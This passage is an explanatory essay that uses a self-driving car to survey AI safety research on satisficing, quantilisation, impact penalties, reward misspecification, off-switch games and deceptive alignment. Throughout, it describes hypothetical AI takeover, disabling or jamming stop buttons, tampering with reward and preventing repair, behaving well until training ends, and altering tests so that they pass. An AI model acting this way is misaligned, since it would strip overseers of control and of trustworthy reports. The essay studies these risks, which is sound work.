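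Such a deal can work as long as the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful system might be too sure of winning to take the deal, so it sees the proposal mainly as a way to get help from earlier, weaker systems.

Too much caution causes a different problem. An overly risk-averse AI would rather take a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 than a 51 per cent chance of getting $394. An overly cautious car would likewise prefer a small, safe interference with its operator to honest work with an uncertain result. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models on gambles with stakes that range up to the astronomical, and tests separately for excessive caution.

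Forethought reports that when researchers trained language models to avoid risk at low stakes, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. The tests used only written offers, and nobody can safely repeat them with a real chance of world domination. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that some models are already a little cautious. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes, and roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. Caution of this size would barely restrain the open-ended car. At a q of 0.5, its bid for control is worth 5 on average, and taking off 15 per cent leaves 4.25, compared with 1 for ordinary driving.

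### Accepting a good-enough result

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behaviour that aims at an acceptable result instead of the best one. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) writes this as a score of 1 for any result above a threshold and 0 for everything else. The car's threshold might be 500 passenger-kilometres a day.

Engineers could build two different cars from this description. One would maximise its probability of passing 500. It would have the same problem as the one-trip car, because some doubt would always remain for it to remove. The other would accept the first plan it found with, say, a 95 per cent chance of passing 500. Ordinary driving would usually meet that threshold, so the car would have no need to look for a more ambitious plan. But a takeover would meet it too, so the car would choose whichever of the two plans it happened to consider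 first.

*New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, mentions another objection. A satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since doing so can be an extremely effective way to reach a target. The car could write a program that pursued as much transport as possible and hand the fleet over to it. The car's own goal would still be modest, but that would not protect people who got in the new program's way.

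The threshold also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple rule in which an agent values each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which it chose that action by how far the action's average result exceeds the target. Suppose the car has spent 70 per cent of its days waiting at the airport, where it averages 22 trips, and 30 per cent at the stadium, where it averages 18. With a target of 20 trips, the airport is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the stadium 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, so the car stays with the airport. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes the intended effect, which is that the agent stops exploring as soon as it finds an action that beats the target.

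With a target of 30, the airport is worth 0.7 × (−8) = −5.6 and the stadium 0.3 × (−12) = −3.6. The car moves to the stadium, although it gets fewer trips there, and after enough days below the target it moves back. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that an agent never settles on one option when its target is too high. This is harmless if the car can choose only between two places to wait. But a superintelligent car with an impossible target could keep searching through all its options, including ways to take control.

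### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's *quantilisation* (2016) limits how unusual the car's plans can be. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each ordinary action, such as how likely a human driver would be to take it. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction f, and picks one of those kept at random, in proportion to its original probability. When f is 1, it imitates the human drivers. As f approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only from things a human might do.

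Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central guarantee:

probability of choosing action a ≤ D(a)/f

Here D(a) is the action's probability in the base distribution. If one human plan in a billion involved seizing the city's traffic signals, a car with f = 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 100 million. Taylor also showed, as MIRI reports, that the expected harm from relying on this car is at most ten times the expected harm from relying on the base distribution. She answers the worry that the car might build a maximiser by noting that if human drivers almost never build one, the quantiliser will almost never build one either.

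This safety limits how clever the car can be. With f at 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of human plans, so it would be comparable to a good taxi driver, well short of superintelligence. To get plans that only one human attempt in a million would match, the manufacturer would have to set f to one in a million. The upper limit on the chance that the car seizes the traffic signals would then rise to one in a thousand.

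Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a harmful plan needs five unusual steps, and a human driver has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of taking each. The driver's chance of completing the plan is one in ten billion. If the car quantilises each step separately with f = 0.1, every step can become ten times as likely, and the chance of the whole plan can rise to one in 100,000. MIRI says ordinary quantilisers behave poorly both in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

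Carey explains that the guarantee limiting harm also assumes a limit on how much better an action can be than its written score suggests. Without that limit, a few human actions with enormous unrecorded benefits could make the base distribution look acceptable on average, even if the high-scoring actions that the quantiliser prefers do serious unrecorded harm.

One of Carey's experiments used a simulated car in a valley between two hills. The designer wanted the car to reach the finish quickly, but the written reward was for being as far to the right as possible. A system that maximised this reward parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. Quantilisers trained on 901 runs by a human player did better than the maximiser, and quantilisers also beat maximisers with a hopping robot and a video pinball game. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human runs in the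 car and pinball tasks. With the robot, the quantiliser that kept only the best hundredth of the runs clearly beat imitation.

An earlier experiment, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), used a grid with real goals worth 0.9 and one tile that falsely displayed a reward of 1. Ordinary reward-maximising learners could not overcome the false tile, but quantilisation helped. These systems were tiny, and engineers still have no agreed way to build a large quantiliser. A co-author of Forethought's risk-aversion proposal told a reader of its newsletter that how to train one is an open problem.

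### Penalties for changing the world

Impact penalties leave the car's goal alone but subtract points for the changes it makes to everything else. They could restrain the car without anyone having to list all the things it must not break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its task reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is

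d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R(x; s) is 1 if x and s are the same state, and gets closer to 0 the longer the agent would need to get from x to s. If the car cuts down an old oak to shorten its route, it can no longer reach any state in which the oak is standing, so d rises. Cutting down a whole wood makes more states unreachable and raises d further. A cruder measure, based only on whether the car could restore the original state, would give the same maximum penalty for one oak as for a hundred.

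The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the world as it was when the car started, other people's irreversible actions count against the car, so it has a reason to prevent them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the car never acted, the car has a reason to undo its own work. It could take the passenger to the station, collect the reward, and then drive her home to reduce the penalty.

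They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and simulate what follows each to catch delayed effects. In their framework, doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This makes sense for a robot standing in a room, but a car that did this on a motorway would crash. Its designers would need a different baseline, such as slowing down and stopping safely.

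Relative reachability has a more serious gap for the question of control. It penalises the car for losing options but not for gaining them, so a car that acquired a power station without destroying anything might pay no penalty. Turner and colleagues close this gap with attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the car a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them, up or down:

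adjusted reward = R − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is the best score the car could still achieve on auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to increases in Qᵢ as well as losses because a robot that hid from engineers who wanted to correct it would keep its options, and so would avoid a penalty that applied only to losses.

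Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, on which the car could score 4 and 6 if it did nothing. Ordinary driving changes these scores to 3.9 and 6.1, so the fraction is 0.2/10 = 0.02. Taking over the road network changes them to 8 and 12, so the fraction is 10/10 = 1. With λ at 0.67, the default value in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.013 for driving and 0.67 for the takeover. The takeover penalty is far larger than the 0.001 the one-trip car could gain from control.

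The 0.67 counts against the open-ended car only once, while it takes over, and the car then provides nine extra units of transport every day. Keeping control adds no further penalty, because by then the car would also keep it by doing nothing. To prevent the takeover, λ would have to be large enough for the one-time penalty to outweigh all the extra transport. But a large λ can stop a car from doing its job. If a run ends when the passenger arrives, the car can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so the fraction is 1 and the adjusted reward for arriving is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found that with λ above 1, the agent never ends the run by reaching its goal.

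In small grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals steered the agent away from side effects. But the version that learned without a model of its environment failed to leave an off switch alone, which is the test that matters most for the car. The agent had two chances to disable the switch before it shut down. If it did nothing at the first chance, it could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately hardly changed the agent's prospects. The penalty was therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiment's usual setting. A suggested remedy is to compare longer simulated futures, which requires a good model of the world.

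Turner later got the method to work in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. But he writes in his thesis that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes how the penalty competes with the task by ranking the agent's five aims in strict order: deference to humans, access to its off switch, truthfulness, limited impact and, finally, the ordinary task. No amount of transport could make up for disabling the off switch, even for a car with an open-ended goal that could always make more trips. However, a car with this ranking might refuse to enter a tunnel where it would briefly lose the operator's signal. Its designers would also have to find a way to instill the ranking in the car.

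In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers, and adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after safe ones. In a modified coding benchmark, the overseers constrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had set against them. The method keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target the user chooses. A target of one in a hundred might be acceptable for scratched bumpers, but raising λ after a successful takeover would be too late.

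## What happens when the transport objective is specified imperfectly

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, imagines a passenger who tells a future self-driving car to take her to the airport as fast as possible. She arrives covered in vomit, with helicopters chasing the car. When she complains that this isn't what she wanted, the car can correctly reply that it did what she asked.

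This is misspecification, a mismatch between the objective someone writes down and the one they want. Tegmark's car drives terribly, but it doesn't try to control anything except itself. A more capable car with the same instruction might trick the police into closing the motorway first, which would spare the passenger her nausea but leave everyone else stuck. Some mistakes in an objective only make a car drive badly, while others give it a reason to seek control.

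### Putting good driving into numbers

An engineer who trains a car with a reward function has to turn the transport objective into a score. Suppose the car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 1,000 points per collision and scores 0 while parked. If it has a collision every 800 kilometres, driving that far earns 800 − 1,000 = −200 points, so staying parked is better. If it has one every 2,000 kilometres, it earns 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 points, so driving is better. The break-even point is one collision per 1,000 kilometres. At that rate, a person who drove 15,000 kilometres a year would have 15 collisions a year, so the penalty is less severe than it may look.

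In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving systems with rewards, studied ten of them closely, and devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Knox and colleagues could estimate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. This is an easy mistake to make. If a 10-kilometre trip earns 1 point per kilometre and a crash loses only 3, crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0.

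Another check works out how often a car could crash before its reward function favoured leaving it parked. Knox and colleagues compared the results with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that, and they report that even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a paper that presented its task as a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

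A lighter penalty for crashes may help early in training, because a system that loses too many points for its first crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a more competent driver, or raising the penalty to its true level as the driving improves.

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, designers also gave points for habits they associated with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of scoring only the results. One publication used a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Rewards for progress can lead to a familiar form of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The agent goes round in circles to collect the same points repeatedly. The car that earns 1 point per kilometre has this problem,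 because it scores more by driving round the ring road all day than by dropping anyone off.

These reward functions are from 2020 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the software in today's robotaxis. But scoring driving has not become simpler. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a good score should cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside. Miles per collision, an official measure, covers two of them.

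### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective leaves out some of the things people care about. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score as far as it can.

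Suppose a city values transport, passenger comfort, quiet streets and clean air equally, and adds the four to get a total. Resources limit the sum of their squares to 100, a limit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example about recommending online content. A superintelligent car manages the city's traffic, but its score counts only transport and comfort.

| | Transport | Comfort | Quiet | Clean air | Car's score | City's total |
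|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the car does the city a lot of good, because transport and comfort were poor and the city had plenty of quiet and clean air. After the midpoint, the car's score keeps rising while the city's total welfare falls, and the city ends up worse off than it was at the start. An engineer who looked only at the first half would conclude that the objective worked well.

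The general theorem requires that the objective stay fixed and that the machine maximize it as far as possible. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also become impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true if each extra unit of an attribute does less good or requires giving up more of the others. Finally, at least one attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. If the law kept quiet and clean air from falling below 4, for example, transport and comfort would stop at about 5.8 each, and the city's total would be 19.7, which is better than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, people eventually become worse off by more than any given amount, whichever attributes the objective includes.

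### How misspecified objectives fare as agents improve

In the city example, the damage comes from the second half of the improvement. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for this pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of increasing size on nine flawed reward functions they wrote for four simulated tasks, including traffic control. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

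One of the traffic tasks had cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journey times, but they wrote a reward for high average speed. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. To see why this scores well, suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average across all 21 is 600/21, or about 28.6, even though the waiting car's passengers never arrive.

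Four of the nine flawed rewards did no such harm. In an old video game about flying a plane along a river, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game's score. More capable agents shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they did well on both measures. A flawed objective is therefore not always dangerous in a more capable agent, but Pan and colleagues stress that the sudden drops came with little warning.

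A more recent paper tries to measure how hard it would be to avoid such flaws altogether. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider objectives that score only outcomes, however the agent brings them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want before a highly capable agent can pursue it safely:

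bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance, averaged over the situations the agent might be in, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The formula uses the outcome with the highest average chance. D measures the gap between the worst average result the designers would accept and the result of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal. The formula divides by p because designers need contingency plans. If the agent cannot achieve the first perfectly safe outcome a designer describes, the designer needs to have described another, and so on through roughly 1/p outcomes.

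Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards having fewer power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. The operator now risks a catastrophic blackout. Each of these tricks is easy to rule out once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues guess that describing a single safe outcome for such a system might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would need millions or billions of such descriptions.

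The alarming conclusion depends heavily on that guess, which assumes that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If acceptable results instead average 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1, and pursuing an arbitrary goal averages 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which a large company might be able to supply.

The theorem also assumes at first that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that it hardly helps, since an agent that can't achieve one outcome in a group probably can't achieve the others. This seems doubtful for the one-trip car, because "an ordinary taxi ride to the station" describes an enormous group of acceptable outcomes, and on most days the car could achieve one of them. Then p would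 be close to 1, and dividing by it would add little to the minimum. An agent that manages a city's entire transport system has no such familiar group to aim for.

The paper defines a "catastrophe" as any average result below a safety threshold, which can be no higher than what an agent that knew nothing would achieve. That could include a takeover, but also a city with no clean air. The paper also finds that a robot with the right limits on its capability can do better than no robot at all, whereas a randomly initialised robot falls over and one with unlimited capability may be disastrous.

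### Errors that give the car a reason to seek control

A car that stops on a slip road or drives in circles is useless, and its owner can tow it away. An error in its objective gives the car a reason to seek control only if controlling something besides itself would raise its score.

A score totalled across a whole city can give a car a reason to control other people's journeys. Suppose a car carries 30 passengers a day and each loses six minutes to traffic. If its objective is to minimise its own passengers' delays, it can save at most 180 minutes a day. If its objective is to minimise delays across the city, where people make 200,000 journeys a day and lose 1.2 million minutes, its own trips account for only 0.015 per cent of the total. Nearly all it could gain then depends on other people's journeys, and it could reduce the total to zero by keeping everyone at home. The car that did not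 merge in Pan's simulation is a small example, since its reward was an average over all the traffic and it gave up its own journey to raise that average.

This error could lead to a takeover only if the car understood the city and had some way to affect other people's travel, such as access to the traffic signals. An attempt would also need a good enough chance of success. Finally, journeys would have to earn no points, because otherwise the car would lower its score by preventing them.

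A different error is to set no penalty for interfering with people. The car that earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,000 per collision loses nothing by jamming the operator's remote stop. As in Russell's coffee problem, even a tiny benefit would then be reason enough to jam it, provided that the car knew about the stop and could interfere without much risk of the attempt backfiring. A penalty for jamming would not cover persuading the operator not to use the stop, or choosing routes with poor reception.

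The third kind of error concerns how the car learns its goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that learns its goal from observations. Suppose the company sends the car a 10 whenever a passenger is satisfied. The car might conclude that its goal is to satisfy passengers, or that its goal is to receive 10s. All its experience fits both, because the 10s have always followed satisfied passengers. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the goal is to receive 10s. If the car tampered with the company's app so that it sent only 10s, the car would receive 10s, as that idea predicts.

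A car that did this would have a reason to stop the company from repairing the app. The same reason would apply to any car that pursued its reward this way, even a reward for something as modest as a punctual trip. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

This conclusion depends on several further assumptions. The car must still receive rewards on the road and plan its actions to obtain them. Whether training would make it care about reward at all is a separate question. It must not start with a strong belief that its goal is to serve passengers. It must also be able to tamper with its reward and defeat the people who would stop it. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, the argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced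 agent can probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game, and part of the argument fails for simple systems with a restricted range of actions. Finally, guarding the app would have to be worth a conflict with humanity. If the app already sent 10s reliably, a risky bid for more control could easily lower the car's expected reward, just as it could for the one-trip car.

Cohen and colleagues discuss possible remedies, including short time horizons, quantilisation and risk aversion, but have concerns about all of them. The forum post *Reward Function Design* is more hopeful about rewards themselves. It suggests that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, although nobody has yet worked out the general principle.

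### Can engineers correct the objective as they go?

LeCun responds to such worries by arguing that competent engineers fix a bad objective when they see what it does. They also have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Russell remarks in Scientific American that if one badly designed household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, nobody would buy household robots again.

The history of driving research partly supports LeCun. Knox and colleagues received accounts of the design process for eight publications, and all eight described trial and error. The designers wrote a reward function, watched how the car behaved, adjusted it and tried again. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the literature, and think this may be because the designers had caught them this way. But they warn that the adjustments may suit only the test conditions. They suspect that designers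 usually train the car for longer after settling on a reward function, which would make the final car more capable than any they had watched. This matters because Pan's experiments show that an agent can behave well at one size and badly at the next.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the idea some mathematical support. In their model, people can keep improving the world by regularly replacing the machine's objective with one that includes whatever they currently care about most. In the city example, someone who checked on the car at the midpoint would see that transport was no longer the city's main problem and could stop there, with a total of 20 instead of 14.1. The guarantee requires that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the machine must not hinder people from changing its objective.

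The specialist car knows too little to interfere with engineers, so they can keep correcting its driving indefinitely. For a more general car, correction works best against errors that only produce bad driving. An error that gives the car a reason to seek control also gives it a reason to prevent correction or to behave well until testing ends. Engineers could still catch such an error before the car became capable enough to hide it, but a sudden change like those in Pan's experiments could leave them little time.

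### Would the car understand what people meant?

Another common reply is that a machine that misread a request for a quick ride could hardly be superintelligent. This is a good objection to Tegmark's example if the example is read as a story about misunderstanding language. A superintelligent car would know, probably better than the passenger did, that she wanted to arrive in time for her flight, in good health and without police chasing her.

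But the car could understand her wishes without acting on them, just as Dung's amoralist understands morality without following it. If the car chooses its actions by a written score, it will use its understanding of the passenger wherever that raises the score. If it predicted that she would complain about the speed, it could lock the doors before she could get out. Understanding her better would help it do this. It would act on her intentions only if its objective gave them some weight.

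The reply is stronger if engineers build the car's understanding into its objective, so that it aims to do what the passenger meant instead of maximising a score. Thorstad's experiment with GPT-4o, which refused to give people tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, suggests that developers have already made some progress on this with language models. The reply then depends on how developers build the system, because intelligence alone would not guarantee the result.

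### A car that is unsure what people want

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposes three principles for doing this. The machine's only purpose is to help people realise their values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices. A household robot would see its owner make coffee in the morning and learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

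A car built on these principles would drive its passengers because it had learned that they want to travel, not because transport was its final goal. It would have a narrow job but a very broad goal. Russell thus addresses the danger of a misspecified narrow goal by giving the machine a different goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty could make a machine willing to let people stop it. Suppose the passenger is late for her flight and the car could drive much faster. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she would welcome this, an outcome worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that it would make her ill, an outcome worth −30. The car has three options.

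| What the car does | Expected value to the passenger |
|---|---|
| Speeds up and disables her stop button | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Announces its plan and lets her stop it | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Letting her decide is best, because she will stop the car only if speeding would be bad for her. The car therefore gains 6 by leaving the button alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their game, a machine never does better by disabling the switch if the person always chooses correctly, and does strictly worse if it is uncertain whether its plan would turn out good or bad. Being switched off was simply a loss in Russell's coffee problem, but here the car can infer from it that its plan was a mistake.

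People don't always choose correctly. Suppose the passenger makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Letting her decide is then worth 8 − 14e, which is more than the 2 from speeding up without asking as long as e is below about 43 per cent. But suppose the car has observed her for years and is 99 per cent sure that she would welcome the extra speed. Speeding up without asking is then worth 9.6, and letting her decide is worth 9.9 − 10.2e. If she is wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time, the car does better by disabling the button. Under Russell's proposal the car is supposed to keep learning what people want, but it has less reason to let them stop it as it becomes more certain of what they want.

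A sensible designer would sometimes want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also find that making the machine permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem, because the machine then becomes much less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more realistic model, where the person communicates her preferences and the machine estimates them. If she is not perfectly rational, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then not always.

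In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why even an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer. In a simple case, if waiting for the passenger's answer made her miss a check-in deadline, the value of letting her decide might drop from 8 to 1, and the car would do better by speeding up without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information. If the car could learn her wishes in another way, it might disable the button first, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

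The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The code suits either the old operating system or the new one, and only the assistant can see which. Only the person knows which system she has.

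| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the best policy sometimes has the assistant run code without asking her.

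Giving the person more information does not reliably fix this, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which it made the assistant defer less. They also proved that a machine that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer. A superintelligent car with better sensors than its passengers and a thorough knowledge of their tastes would come close to meeting that condition. It would then gain little from letting the operator stop it, even though it wanted only what was best for everyone.

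In all these games, however, the machine bypasses people only when doing so benefits them on average. That would be acceptable if the car's beliefs about people were accurate. The greater danger is that its list of possible human values leaves out the right one. Suppose the designers never considered that people might care about quiet streets, so the car gives this no probability. If a resident presses the stop button at two in the morning, the car will conclude that she has made a mistake, and it will have more reason to ignore her the more confident it is that it knows what she wants.

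## Whether training on a narrow task produces a narrow goal

Suppose the manufacturer writes a flawless reward function, which scores a point for each passenger the car delivers safely and gives proper weight to everything else people care about. Training could still produce a car with a different goal, because many goals could lead to the same scores on the training roads.

A car trained on passenger trips could learn different goals, such as delivering passengers, keeping the route ahead clear, or keeping its score high. On the training roads, a clear route always leads to the passenger's destination and every delivery raises the score, so cars with any of these goals drive identically. Their scores are therefore the same, so training can't use them to select one goal over another. The cars behave differently only in situations that weren't part of training.

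| Situation | Deliver passengers | Keep the route clear | Keep the score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training road | Drives to the station | Drives to the station | Drives to the station |
| A crowd fills the station forecourt | Waits, or stops round the corner | Turns back to an empty road | Does whatever still scores |
| The car can edit its own trip records | Leaves them alone | Leaves them alone | Adds trips that never happened |
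| The last passenger has gone home | Has nothing to do until morning | Goes on managing traffic | Goes on guarding the records |

A car that learned to keep the route clear would have a goal that involves other people's traffic and has no end point. Training on a narrow task can therefore produce a goal that gives the car more reason to seek control than the intended goal would. It could also produce a harmless goal, such as staying in the left-hand lane.

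### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose, because someone designed it to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. Engineers often build such a search into a machine deliberately, but Hubinger and colleagues focus on the case where a network learns to search during training because searching helps with the task. They call this network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below").

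Two cars might both take the detour when a barrier blocks the road, one because it has learned to turn left at barriers and the other because it compares routes. Only the second is an optimiser. If the left turn led into a river, the first car would need a separate habit for rivers, while the second would look for another way round. Only the second could also come up with a plan nobody had trained it to carry out, such as getting the barrier removed.

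A learned optimiser's objective can differ from the one its engineers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that tries to reach doors scores the same as one that tries to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the trained agent might go to a door or to a red object. Purely as an analogy, they also compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who pursue other aims and sometimes decide not to have children.

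A more worrying possibility is called deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser might understand the training objective and pursue it only as a means to a different goal. A car that wanted clear roads, and knew that its engineers would retrain it if they found out, would drive perfectly until training ended. The specialist car couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know that engineers could retrain it.

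In 2019 this was a theoretical argument. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood. They also wrote that it was unclear whether a system needs internal search to have a coherent goal, or whether internal search is enough to give it one.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. A self-driving car that drove flawlessly through its first snowfall to the wrong town would be an example. If it skidded off the road instead, it would have lost its skills.

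Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, although the reward function had specified the intended goal correctly.

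A goal of running to the wall would explain this behavior as well as a goal of running right, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same agent had learned different, incorrect versions of the task from one training run.

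In a maze version, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although their training reward had never depended on whether they followed colour or shape.

The experiment closest to the question of control is a game with keys and chests. The agent scores only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. It had come to collect a resource for its own sake. A car trained where chargers were scarce might hoard electricity in the same way. The weight w that the car puts on power for its own sake could then be above zero even though no engineer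 put it there, which weakens LeCun's assurance that machines will lack drives that nobody builds in. However, the game is small, and hoarding keys is very different from wanting to dominate anyone.

Later work reproduced the CoinRun result and showed how to avoid it. In *CoinRun* (2023), agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps still learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level went to the coin wherever it was.

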